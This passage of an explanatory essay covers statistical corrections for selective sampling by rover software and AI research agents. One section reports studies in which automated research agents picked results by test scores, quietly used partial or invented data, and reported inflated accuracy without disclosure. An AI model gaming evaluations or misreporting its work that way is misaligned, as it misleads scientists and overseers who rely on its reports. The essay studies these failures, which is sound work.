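*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) gives a formula for the error that remains here. The weighted estimate falls short by whatever the ignored items would have contributed to the average. In the example, that is 0.76 × 4 = 3.04, so the estimate is 2.40. Averaging only over the kind of rock the rover measured gives 10. Neither is close to the true average of 5.44, and nothing in the 100 measurements shows that ordinary rocks contain 4 units.

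AEGIS comes close to this case at every stop, because it selects the top-ranked candidate and the others have no chance of being measured. Over a long drive it does measure some ordinary rocks, mostly where it finds nothing better or makes a mistake. Giving those rocks extra weight assumes that they resemble the ordinary rocks it passed over beside pale bedrock, which may be false if, for instance, many of the rocks beside the bedrock are pieces of it.

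Weighting also fails when selection depends on something that nobody recorded. Suppose half of the ordinary rocks contain 2 units and half contain 6, and the software can outline the richer ones more easily because they have less dust on them. If all seven measured ordinary rocks come from the richer half, the weighted estimate is 6.96 instead of 5.44. The effective sample size is still 12, so checking it would not reveal the error.

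Estimating the missing probabilities afterwards is unreliable. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) tested this on sound-recognition systems whose developers had labelled only part of the test data. One way of estimating the weights overcorrected under one selection strategy and made no correction when the software had picked the examples with the least certain predictions.

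### What ten random measurements buy

A *random reserve* is a share of the observing budget that a mission assigns by chance. If the rover in the example chooses 90 rocks by its usual rule and 10 at random, it measures about 86 preferred rocks instead of 93, but its effective sample size doubles.

| Random measurements out of 100 | Preferred rocks measured | Ordinary rocks measured | Effective sample size |
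| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93 | 7 | 12 |
| 5 | 90 | 10 | 18 |
| 10 | 86 | 14 | 24 |
| 20 | 79 | 21 | 35 |
| 100 | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The gain is large because the original sample contained few ordinary rocks. About three in four randomly chosen rocks are ordinary, so ten random measurements roughly double the number of ordinary rocks in the sample, and each one then represents 55 rocks instead of 109.

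Reserving some measurements for random selection matters even more if the rule never picks ordinary rocks. The sample then can't estimate the overall average, but choosing ten of the measurements at random would make it as informative for that purpose as about 13 random observations. Farquhar and colleagues similarly recommend that software designed to take the top-ranked item should instead pick at random with some small probability.

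A mission could also sort the candidates into groups and draw at random within each. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves that this gives an unbiased average however the groups are chosen, as long as the size of each group is known and at least one candidate is drawn from it at random. The average can still be imprecise. If the sample in the example had 99 preferred rocks and one ordinary one, its average would be less precise than one from two rocks chosen at random.

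Picking at random from the rocks the software has outlined can correct for its ranking, but misses any rocks it failed to outline. Picking random points on the ground can include those rocks, although many of the points will land on soil.

If the mission labels the random picks, researchers can also use them to check everything else. In the example with dust, the seven or eight ordinary rocks in the reserve would average about 4 units, while the ordinary rocks chosen by the rule averaged 6. Researchers would learn from such a gap that the rule was selecting on something missing from their weights.

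### Modelling the choice along with the rocks

If a finished survey had no random reserve, researchers can try to model how its locations were chosen. In the joint model of Diggle and colleagues, one hidden field affects both the measured values and the density of measurements, so a lack of measurements in an area provides information about the values there. If the fitted model indicates that people preferred places with high values, its estimates for the places they avoided are lower.

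The joint model can recover information that weighting can't, but only by assuming that the field follows a Gaussian distribution and that the density of measurements rises or falls exponentially with it. Vedensky and colleagues compared a version of the joint model with weighting in two sets of simulations. In the first, a fixed formula concentrated the measurements near the centre of the map. In the second, the data followed the joint model's assumptions.

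| Method | Mean squared error, measurements concentrated near centre | Mean squared error, joint model's assumptions true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 2.551 | 0.382 |
| Weights estimated from the locations | 0.121 | 0.332 |
| True weights | 0.081 | 0.304 |
| Joint model | 0.380 | 0.245 |

Every correction helped, but the joint model performed best only where its assumptions held, and there it took about 49 times as long to run as the uncorrected model. Using real lead measurements from an uneven 1997 survey of Galicia, it also predicted high lead along the south-eastern edge, where neither of the other methods nor the regular survey of 2000 showed any. Lead levels could have changed in three years, but the disagreement between methods using the same 1997 data is harder to explain.

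Estimated weights are quicker and assume less about the form of the preference. But Hsiao and Waller (2025), in *Inverse sampling intensity weighting for preferential sampling adjustment*, warn that the usual way of estimating them, smoothing the density of the locations, has few theoretical guarantees. They also found that the accuracy of a model's parameter estimates was largely unrelated to how well it predicted the map.

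Before correcting anything, researchers can test whether a survey was preferential. In Watson's test, they first map the quantity with an ordinary method and measure how strongly the clustering of locations correlates with high or low values. They then simulate many sets of locations chosen without regard to the quantity. If the real correlation is stronger than nearly all the simulated ones, the survey was probably preferential. In simulations, the test worked well with as few as 50 measurements.

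The test assumes that the hidden field drives the preference, that the field varies smoothly enough for the number of measurements, and that the density of measurements consistently rises or consistently falls as the field's value increases. A novelty detector could easily break the last assumption by favouring both very bright and very dark rocks. The two preferences might cancel out, and the test could then miss a strongly selected sample.

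Sometimes researchers can leave the preference out of the model. Lu and colleagues proved that ordinary regression still gives the right slopes, and that the error in its intercept equals the covariance between the measured field and the one that drives the sampling. Researchers can estimate that covariance from the same data and subtract it. In simulations with a true intercept of 1, the estimates averaged 1.39 with a standard method that ignored the preference, 1.06 with the corrected version and 0.96 with a joint model. The correction took just over a second and the joint model about 12 minutes.

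The correction worked less well when the sampling followed a second field that was related, but not proportional, to the measured one. Its intercept then averaged 1.21, compared with 1.07 for the joint model, although it gave a better estimate of how quickly the field varied with distance. The proof requires both fields to be Gaussian, as well as an exponential sampling density and a very large region.

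One advantage of machine selection is that researchers can know which variables influenced it. Vedensky and colleagues note that researchers can account for selection by including all such variables in their model, but that they rarely know them all. They do for AEGIS's ranking, which uses only features it calculates from the picture. Among rocks with the same features, whether AEGIS chose a rock is therefore unrelated to the rock's chemistry. A researcher could estimate how chemistry varies with brightness, size and shape among the measured rocks, then use that to predict the chemistry of the rejected ones. This would work well for rejected rocks similar to measured ones, but for the darkest rocks it would mean extrapolating beyond the data. It also wouldn't account for human decisions about where to drive and where to point the camera.

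### When a model chooses its own training data

Machine-learning researchers meet the same bias in *active learning*, where a model chooses which examples people should label for it. The model tends to pick hard or unusual examples, so its average error on them overstates its error on the whole collection. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by weighting the m-th example chosen by:

weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

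N is the number of examples available, M is the number that people will label, and q is the probability with which the software picked this example from those still unlabelled. If every remaining example had an equal chance, (N − m + 1) × q and the weight are both 1. With 1,000 examples and 100 labels, the first pick gets a weight of 0.55 if it had twice the equal chance, and 1.90 if it had half the equal chance. The additional terms are needed because the software never picks the same example twice.

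Weighting doesn't always reduce precision. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the chance of selection is exactly proportional to the value being averaged, the weighted estimate has no sampling error. In the rock example, this would mean choosing preferred rocks 44 per cent of the time at the first draw. Nobody can set such probabilities without already knowing the answer, but the result suggests that a moderate preference for rich rocks, far weaker than the rover's, could beat random sampling.

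Removing the bias helped Farquhar and colleagues fit straight lines with less data. With neural networks, removing it made no difference or made the results slightly worse. They explain that a flexible network fits its training data too closely and so underestimates its error, while active learning makes the error look larger. In their account, these two effects partly cancel out.

Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested that explanation with networks that overfit less. If it were right, the correction should have helped these networks, but it had no visible effect. Murray and colleagues suggest that the correction's weights added enough random variation to cancel the benefit of removing bias, which would also explain the earlier results, but they didn't test this directly. Even if a model trained on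 selected data predicts well, a plain average of those data may still be wrong.

Later work has mostly used the weights to evaluate finished models, where overfitting isn't an issue. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applies them to language models. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) adds easily obtained predictions for every item, labelled or not, and uses the labelled items to correct those predictions.

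The same idea would work for rocks. Suppose software predicts from the pictures that each preferred rock will measure 9 units and each ordinary one 5. The average prediction over all 1,000 rocks is 5.96. Measurements show that the predictions are 1 unit too low for preferred rocks and 1 unit too high for ordinary ones. Weighted by each type's share of the rocks, the correction is 0.24 − 0.76 = −0.52, which brings the estimate to 5.44. Even bad predictions leave the estimate unbiased, although they can make it less precise. If the part of the estimate based on predictions has a correlation of 0.8 with the part based on measurements, the variance can fall by up to 64 per cent. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also select a small share of items uniformly at random, because the estimate is only guaranteed to be unbiased if every item has some chance of selection.

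### What the software has to write down

All these corrections need information about the candidates that the software rejected. AEGIS sends much of it to Earth. According to Wagstaff and colleagues, the rover returns the identity of the picture, the targets that Rockster outlined and the settings used to rank them. The researchers needed those records to compare AEGIS with novelty detectors that had never run on the rover.

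For a full audit, researchers would want each candidate's features and score, any filter that removed it, and the exact software version and settings. If some choices were random, they would also need the probability of each choice and a label on the random ones. Such a log is small. Nine features for each of the 6,005 candidates in that comparison, at four bytes per number, take up about 216 kilobytes, which even the slow link that designers expect from Enceladus could send in under a minute. The pictures take up far more room, but without them researchers can't look for rocks that the software failed to outline.

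Some missions won't be able to send the pictures. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021) studied how JPL staff might run a largely autonomous mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. In one of their scenarios, the spacecraft watches for sudden changes in Neptune's magnetic field and deletes the detailed data if it detects none. In another, it looks for plumes on Triton, and people on Earth have to work out whether a report of "no plume" means that there was none or that someone set the detection threshold too high.

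Castano and colleagues propose comparing such explanations using the detector's known error rates and results from many observations. Suppose scientists expect a plume in 30 per cent of pictures, and the detector finds 80 per cent of plumes and never raises a false alarm. A single negative result leaves an 8 per cent chance that a plume was there. If these figures were right, twenty independent negatives in a row would happen only 0.4 per cent of the time, so either the detector is faulty or plumes are rarer than expected. Checking a random sample of the "empty" pictures would help to tell which.

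Their planning tools could also supply something close to an inclusion probability for each observation in advance. The tools simulate the onboard software thousands of times under varying conditions and count how often it carries out each observation. In a trial, one scientist learned that adding a colleague's observation would cut the chance of their own being carried out from nearly 100 per cent to 70. Weights based on these figures would be only as accurate as the simulation, but they would be better than guesses made years later.

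The trial is weak evidence. Its six participants, two of them from the research team, used mock-ups that a facilitator operated for them. They generally completed their tasks. The display did not yet include the tool for inferring unseen states, so the trial couldn't test whether operators would reconstruct a real decision correctly from incomplete data.

### When random observations are a waste

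A scientist with a few minutes of laser time may reasonably object to spending any of it on a randomly chosen rock. The objection is right if the only aim is to find out whether something exists, or to test a hypothesis about pale bedrock. It is also right when an opportunity is unique. A spacecraft that passes a plume once shouldn't risk missing it to photograph a random patch of ice. And on a flyby with time for five observations, one random observation would provide almost no information about the whole surface.

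Random choice can also be less efficient than deliberately filling gaps. In *Optimal Design in Geostatistics under Preferential Sampling*, Ferreira and Gamerman (2015) calculated where new measurements would be most useful and found that the best sites changed substantially once their model allowed for preferential choice of the earlier ones. A team with a good model of its own preferences could probably do better than random choice, but a team with a bad model could put the new measurements in the wrong places and have no independent data to reveal the mistake.

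The objection is much weaker for a long mission whose data other people will use to describe all the ground. In the example, a 10 per cent reserve makes the average for preferred rock about 4 per cent less precise, but reduces the typical error in the average for all rock by nearly 30 per cent. Where there is time for two measurements, the rover can take its first choice and pick the other at random, so the random picks don't have to replace the best targets.

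If Curiosity's team had replaced a tenth of its 596 AEGIS targets with random points, it would have lost about six AEGIS targets a year. The roughly 60 random points would have provided the comparison group that the AEGIS targets lack. If preferred material covered about 24 per cent of the ground, the team could have used them to estimate that share to within about 11 percentage points.

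## Do AI research agents bias or narrow what gets studied?

It is much harder to find out what an AI research agent has passed over than what a rover has. A rover team can set aside some measurements for randomly chosen rocks, but nobody can draw a random sample from all the questions a scientist might have asked.

An AI research agent may choose which question to study, which sources to read, which experiments to run and which results to report. In controlled tests, researchers have measured biases, some of them large, in the choices of sources, experiments and results. For the choice of question, they have measured how similar different AI models' hypotheses are, but the claim that agents will narrow science as a whole is still a prediction. The largest study relevant to that prediction is of scientists who use AI tools, mostly tools much simpler than today's agents.

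### Picking results by their test scores

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can carry out a machine-learning project from task description to finished paper without human help.

Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit a model to the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and use the test set once to estimate how well the chosen version will do on new data. If they choose the version with the best test score, that estimate comes out too high. Suppose a researcher tests five methods on 500 examples, and each method has a true accuracy of 70 per cent. Each score will typically be off by about 2 points, so the best of the five scores will average about 72.4 per cent if the errors are independent. With 50 such methods,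 the best score would average about 74.6 per cent.

Both systems try several versions of a project, then use a language model with access to the test results to judge which one to develop or report. To find out whether those results affect the choice, Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects for each system and took five candidates from each project. Each project's candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and changed nothing else. Each system chose ten times from each original set and ten times from each altered set, for a total of 200 choices per column in this table.

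| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

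If the test scores had played no part, each system's two columns would differ only by chance. But The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the fifth candidate to choosing it about half the time. Agent Laboratory changed less and still chose the first candidate more often than any other.

The 200 choices come from only 20 projects, so they are not independent, but the shift is too large for that to matter much. It is less clear how much harm this does. A careful person might also reject a candidate with excellent training and validation scores but a terrible test score, because it looks as if something has gone wrong. The usual safeguard is to hide the test scores until after the choice. Luo and colleagues also measured which candidate each system picked, and this doesn't show how much the accuracy figures in its papers were inflated. When the training, validation and test rankings agree,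 the system would have picked the same candidate without seeing the test scores. The inflation should be worst when an agent tries many versions of similar quality.

### Easy datasets and undisclosed shortcuts

The same study tested three earlier choices, all on a task in which a program has to work out a hidden rule that accepts some sequences of coloured shapes and rejects others. The task was invented, so no model could have memorised the answers from the internet.

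In the first test, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, which ranged from easy to extremely hard. The datasets had random letters for names, and the researchers shuffled the list every time. Without any information about earlier results, The AI Scientist v2 chose about equally from all five levels of difficulty. When the researchers added the best previous score on each dataset, the easiest level's share of its choices rose from 18 to 47 per cent. The easy datasets had high previous scores, so the system favoured problems on which others had already done well.

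Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy or hard datasets. In 82 per cent of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list. Because the researchers had shuffled the list, this amounted to choosing at random. But real lists usually start with the most popular or relevant items, so choosing this way could lead many agents to use the same few datasets.

In the second test, the researchers checked for cheating by mislabelling 20 or 30 per cent of the test examples, so that an honest method should score no more than about 80 or 70 per cent. Neither system trained on the test data. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only a small part of the data or made up its own data, and in three of those it reported 100 per cent accuracy. Agent Laboratory took similar shortcuts in two of its 20 runs and mentioned them in neither paper. Some of The AI Scientist v2's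 papers also left out the shortcuts.

The third test offered two equally reasonable ways to measure accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. The researchers arranged the errors in the test data so that one measure would give a lower score, and a system that picked flattering results would report the higher one. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure whenever the instructions listed it first, even when it gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both, but in about 40 per cent of runs it reported neither and used some other measure. These choices were arbitrary, but they could still bias a literature if many agents receive instructions that list the options in the same order.

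Someone who reads only the finished paper will probably miss all this. Luo and colleagues had another language model classify a balanced mix of sound and flawed projects, including some with flaws the researchers had added by hand. Given only the paper, the model classified 51 per cent correctly, about the same as guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it reached 74 per cent, but it still wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects.

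### How far the 2025 results apply to current agents

In the study, The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, an early-2025 OpenAI model. Current models are far more capable and can work for longer and in larger teams. A better model might recognise that it shouldn't choose candidates by test score, or that it should disclose a substitute dataset. But the judging step could use the test scores only because the software gave it access to them, and a better model with the same access might make the same choice. Agents that try more candidates also have more chances to find one that scores well by luck.

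Some evidence suggests that agents still handle results poorly. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite an evaluation by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of the runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26 per cent. The choice of underlying model accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding software for 1.5 per cent. The model's influence is a reason to expect 2026 agents to differ from the two that Luo and colleagues tested, and to rerun the selection test on them.

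### How the order of documents changes what an agent reads

An agent can report its results honestly and still mislead if it has read a one-sided set of sources. Deep research agents, which search for documents and write reports with citations, are vulnerable to this because each document they read can affect the next search. Xiao, Wang and colleagues measured the effect in *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) by changing the order in which such agents found the same documents.

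Xiao and colleagues gave each document a score from −1 (evidence against a claim) to +1 (evidence in favour). If a collection has six documents scored +1 and four scored −1, its average is 0.2. An agent that reads only three of the supporting documents and one of the opposing ones gets an average of 0.5. The researchers call such an average the "evidential conclusion". They did not measure whether the text of the agent's report changed.

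One experiment used Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, with its search tool replaced by one that drew on a fixed collection of documents about 36 disputed claims. One version of the tool favoured supporting documents and the other opposing ones. The agent ran three times on each claim with each version, for 108 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair started with the same query and used the same random numbers, so identical rankings would have led to identical choices.

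After two documents, the average scores in a pair differed by 0.58, equivalent to replacing 29 per cent of the documents read with ones from the opposite side. By the fourth search, 64 per cent of the pairs had produced different queries, so the agents differed in what they looked for as well as in what they found. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, which was 0.96 with different search software and up to ten rounds.

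The gaps were smaller for medical questions, about 0.24 in one set of searches and 0.04 in another. Because the researchers slanted the rankings deliberately, the experiment shows how heavily an agent can depend on its search tool, but not how slanted ordinary search tools are.

Another 4,800 runs, on medical questions, tested the effects of letting the agent choose documents and letting it decide when to stop. In some runs the agent chose what to read, and in others the software chose uniformly at random. The agent also either decided when to stop or had to complete ten rounds. The effect of letting it choose documents was moderately repeatable for a given question, with a correlation of about 0.68 across three repeats, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The effect of letting it decide when to stop was hardly repeatable, with a correlation of about 0.10. So on a given question, the agent's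 choice of documents shifted the evidence in a fairly consistent direction, though that direction could differ between questions. The correlation doesn't measure how large the shift was.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to correct the average by inverse-probability weighting. They predicted every document's score, then weighted the errors in those predictions for the documents the agent read:

corrected average = average prediction + (1/K) × sum of [(score − prediction) / (N × p × s)]

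N is the number of documents, K is the maximum number of rounds, p is the chance of choosing that document, and s is the chance that the search gets that far. For short searches, the researchers keep only part of this adjustment because it varies so much.

In the Open Deep Research test, the correction reduced the average error from 0.573 to 0.229, but the predictions alone had an error of 0.240, so nearly all the improvement came from having a prediction for the unread documents. In the ten-round test, using the same guess for every claim gave a smaller error (0.279) than the corrected average (0.310). The method also needs a known collection of documents, which the open web doesn't provide.

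### The argument that agents will amplify publication bias

Even an agent that read everything available would have a one-sided record, because journals publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that research agents could turn this bias into skewed searches at machine speed. Rough estimates support the argument, but nobody has measured the whole process in a working agent.

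Chauhan starts with the *null result gap*:

gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

For psychology, Chauhan puts the first share at about 92 per cent and the second, based on a project that repeated 100 studies, at about 36 per cent, a gap of 0.56. Chauhan's estimates of the gap for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. An agent that took the published psychology literature at face value would be far too optimistic about the next hypothesis of the same kind.

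Chauhan then follows the literature through three stages. A search for evidence on a hypothesis tends to find papers that support it, partly because abstracts often leave out negative results. A language model turns those papers into a tidy, confident summary. An automated reviewer favors confident, novel proposals, and its choices determine what the agent works on next. Chauhan assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which together give 2.18, or 1.52 with more cautious values. If later agents read the papers these agents produce, the distortion could grow with each round.

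Chauhan based the multipliers on studies of publishing, summarising and automated judging, but chose their values by judgement. By definition, none of them can be less than 1, so the formula can't show a reduction in bias, which an agent told to look for failed replications might achieve. The product is also hard to interpret. Multiplying psychology's gap by 2.18 gives 1.22, although the gap itself can't exceed 1. Chauhan acknowledges that the result is only an index.

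The evidence is better for some of the individual steps. Chauhan cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers and never mentioned the retractions or concerns. In another, three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers. Bisht and colleagues give an example of what can be lost when failed experiments go unpublished. In 2016, chemists trained a model on unpublished records that included failed attempts to make crystals, and its suggestions succeeded more often than those of experienced chemists.

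A direct test would be to give one agent two versions of the same literature, one with the failed studies and one without, and compare the hypotheses it pursues. Chauhan proposes experiments along these lines. Until someone runs them, the expected direction of the bias is plausible, but its size is unknown.

### An agent that proposed what linguists already knew

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics*, describe an agent that started from familiar ideas. They connected Anthropic's Claude Opus to a searchable collection of 69 English-language texts, about five million words and punctuation marks in total, and asked it to investigate intensifiers (words such as "very" and "utterly") without further guidance.

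The agent began with four hypotheses, including that intensifiers replace each other over time and that some lose their original meaning. Linguists had already written about all four. When Yu and colleagues asked the same model for its analysis without giving it the texts, it produced six hypotheses that also matched the existing literature. They conclude that the model was mostly recalling hypotheses from its training data.

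The agent added a fifth hypothesis after finding that "really" was 20 times as common in plays as in poetry. It proposed that intensifiers vary with the formality of the text. Yu and colleagues treat this as a partial exception, since nobody had asked about it. But the model had also predicted, without the texts, that "really" would be more common in informal writing. The texts were still useful for measuring the difference and testing the prediction, but the model could produce the idea without them.

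Yu and colleagues warn that an agent may favour topics it "knows" will produce results and fail to examine patterns missing from the literature, but they haven't measured this. They chose intensifiers because linguists had studied them closely and could check the answers, so the agent was unlikely to find mostly new patterns. They suggest planting an artificial pattern in the texts to see whether the agent finds it, which would be a better test.

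Three separate runs produced the same main findings, so repeating the search did little to widen it. Bisht and colleagues found that using several models also brought only a small gain when they asked 12 models from four companies to propose new hypotheses extending 50 published papers on materials science and 52 on biology.

The Vendi score measures variety by estimating how many different items a set contains. Ten identical hypotheses would score 1, and ten completely unrelated ones would score 10. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9, and ten from ten different models scored 3.6. For biology, the scores were 2.6 and 3.1.

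This is good evidence that asking another company's model adds little variety. It doesn't show that the models are less varied than people, because the experiment compared them only with each other. Ten biologists asked to extend the same paper might also propose similar things. Bisht and colleagues suspect that the models agree because training on human preferences rewards familiar answers. The similarity fits that explanation, but models trained on much of the same literature might agree anyway.

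### Do scientists who use AI study fewer topics?

The most prominent evidence on science as a whole is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which analysed 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. A language model classified each paper by whether its title and abstract showed that the researchers had used AI. It labelled 310,957 papers (0.75 per cent) as AI papers, and its labels agreed well with those of experts on a sample.

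Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. But AI papers covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than other papers, and the papers that cited them cited one another 22 per cent less.

Some of the difference in output could come from how the groups were formed. In their career analysis, Hao and colleagues count scientists as AI users if they have published any AI paper. If AI papers were spread at random, someone with three papers would have a 2 per cent chance of being counted, and someone with 30 would have a 20 per cent chance. Productive scientists would then be heavily overrepresented in the AI group even if AI had no effect on anyone's output. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because AI users' advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. They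 say they can't fully establish the causal link.

The figure of 4.63 per cent is often easier to repeat than to interpret, because nobody counted topics. Software turned each title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Hao and colleagues then took batches of papers and calculated:

centre = average position of the papers in the batch

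knowledge extent = distance from the centre to the farthest paper

The extent of each batch therefore depends heavily on one unusual paper. If the farthest paper is 13 units from the centre in one batch and 12.4 in another, the second batch's extent is 4.6 per cent smaller, even if the other papers cover the same topics. Hao and colleagues compared medians over many batches, so a single odd paper can't explain their overall result. By a second measure, based on how evenly papers were spread across the space, AI papers were also more concentrated in all six sciences.

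AI papers do seem to be somewhat more alike than other papers, but this comparison doesn't show that science narrowed when scientists adopted AI. Papers that share a method probably share some vocabulary, which could bring them closer together in this space. Comparing AI papers with papers that share another technique, such as gene sequencing, would show how much of the 4.63 per cent is specific to AI. And a small, concentrated group of papers narrows science only if its growth draws people away from other topics. Bisht and colleagues cite the study as documentation that AI pushes research towards measurable problems, but the study can't establish that.

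The 22 per cent figure is similarly ambiguous. To measure engagement, Hao and colleagues took papers that cite the same earlier paper and checked how often they also cite each other. They interpret the lower rate for AI papers as a sign that many researchers are working on the same popular problems with little contact. But if an AI paper introduces a useful tool, people in unrelated fields may cite it and have no reason to cite one another. The study also found that papers citing an AI paper span a 3.46 per cent wider range of topics than papers citing non-AI papers, which fits this second reading.

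As further evidence of overlapping work, Hao and colleagues report that the closest pairs of papers that don't cite each other are much closer than the closest pairs that do. But the study had about ten times as many non-citing pairs, so the closest of them would probably be closer even without a difference in behaviour.

The availability of data affected where scientists in the study adopted AI, while funding and a topic's earlier impact made almost no difference. This may be the study's most useful clue about the cause. If scientists mainly use AI where data are plentiful, topics with little data could fall behind. That would be a larger concern with agents that choose their own questions than in the study, where most of the AI papers used older methods on problems that people had chosen.

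### Where AI has widened the search

If the same explanation holds, AI could widen research by supplying data where there were none. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to have done this. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions almost at once. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins whose shape had not previously been known then rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins whose shape was already known.

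This is stronger causal evidence than the comparison of AI papers with other papers, because AlphaFold's predictions arrived suddenly and mattered most for one group of proteins. Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early drug development had shifted in the same way. AlphaFold is also a tool and doesn't choose what to study. But its effect on basic research is evidence against the idea that AI always draws scientists towards well-studied subjects.

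AI systems can also reach conclusions that experts hadn't expected. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. A model that could only repeat the consensus in its training data would have been unlikely to find this proof.

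The disproof is evidence against the claim that AI can't depart from accepted ideas. It is weaker evidence about which questions AI would choose, because Erdős had posed this one 80 years earlier and it was already famous. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, since a proof can be checked without an experiment. Bisht and colleagues accept this and limit their argument to the natural sciences, where a single attempt to make a material can take months and the result still needs interpreting.

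AI safety offers an example outside pure mathematics. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reports that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence that agents can search well among possible solutions. But these failures were already well defined and measurable, so the agents could test each idea and keep what worked. They had no such score for deciding which failures deserved attention. In the TASTE test, models did little better than chance at predicting which safety proposals researchers would prefer.

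## What should an agent that chooses its own observations be asked to value?

An agent that chooses its own questions needs some reason to prefer one question to another, and someone has to supply it. That makes the choice of observations a problem of *value specification*: stating what a system should pursue in a form it can act on. The argument runs like this:

1. Choosing observations means ranking possible knowledge by how much it is worth having.
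2. No short rule captures that ranking.
3. The scientific record doesn't show what the agent rejected.
4. So if the agent's rule is wrong, later researchers probably won't notice.

This argument is fairly strong for an agent that is free to study anything, but much weaker for a rover or an agent with one well-defined problem.

### Ranking what is worth knowing

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought scientists needed to rank hypotheses because testing them can take so much work. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901, republished 2013), he points out that disproving a single hypothesis can take several able people their whole working lives, and that the number of possible hypotheses may be infinite.

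Ranking measurements by expected information gain involves values, because someone has to choose the question before the calculation can start. The calculation ranks measurements by how many bits of uncertainty they are expected to remove, and it counts all bits equally. Learning whether a pale rock is quartz or salt can yield one bit, and so can learning whether a rock contains traces of life.

Philosophers of science have no common scale for choosing between experiments. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, recommends weighing the knowledge an experiment is likely to produce against its cost, but he concedes that general guidelines for comparing gains in knowledge are very limited. Fischer (2026), in *Pursuitworthy Experiments*, gives the example of Penning traps, which hold charged particles in place for precise measurements. They are simpler and cheaper than particle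 colliders but not necessarily a better use of money, because they answer different questions. Funding bodies still have to divide money between experiments in distant fields, although Fischer writes that "there may simply be no meaningful comparison" of their scientific promise.

Fischer also thinks people can compare experiments in considerable detail when they address the same question. An agent choosing between two ways of measuring the same quantity therefore needs little instruction about values, because whoever chose the quantity has already made the main judgement. Deciding what the agent should value gets harder as the range of questions it can choose from grows.

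### Rules for deciding what to pursue

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan separated the decision to treat a theory as true from the decision to work on it. As Fischer explains, Laudan judges whether to accept a theory by how many problems it has solved, weighted by their significance, and whether to pursue a research tradition by how fast it is solving them. Suppose one tradition has solved 100 equally significant problems and solves two more a year, while a newer one has solved ten and solves five more a year. A scientist could reasonably rely on the older tradition and work on the newer one.

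Distinguishing whether a hypothesis is true from whether it is worth pursuing is useful for designing agents, because an agent that is good at judging truth may still choose badly what to work on. Fleisher (2022) notes in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* that a theory can be worth pursuing because it is testable or suggests new experiments, neither of which has to be evidence that it is true.

Laudan's rule is short enough to give to an agent, but someone still has to make the hard decisions about what counts as one problem and how significant it is. An agent could raise its rate of progress by splitting one problem into five. The rule also can't rank a tradition that is too new to have a rate of progress. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (Von Eckardt, 1990) criticises the rule, focusing particularly on the dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing.

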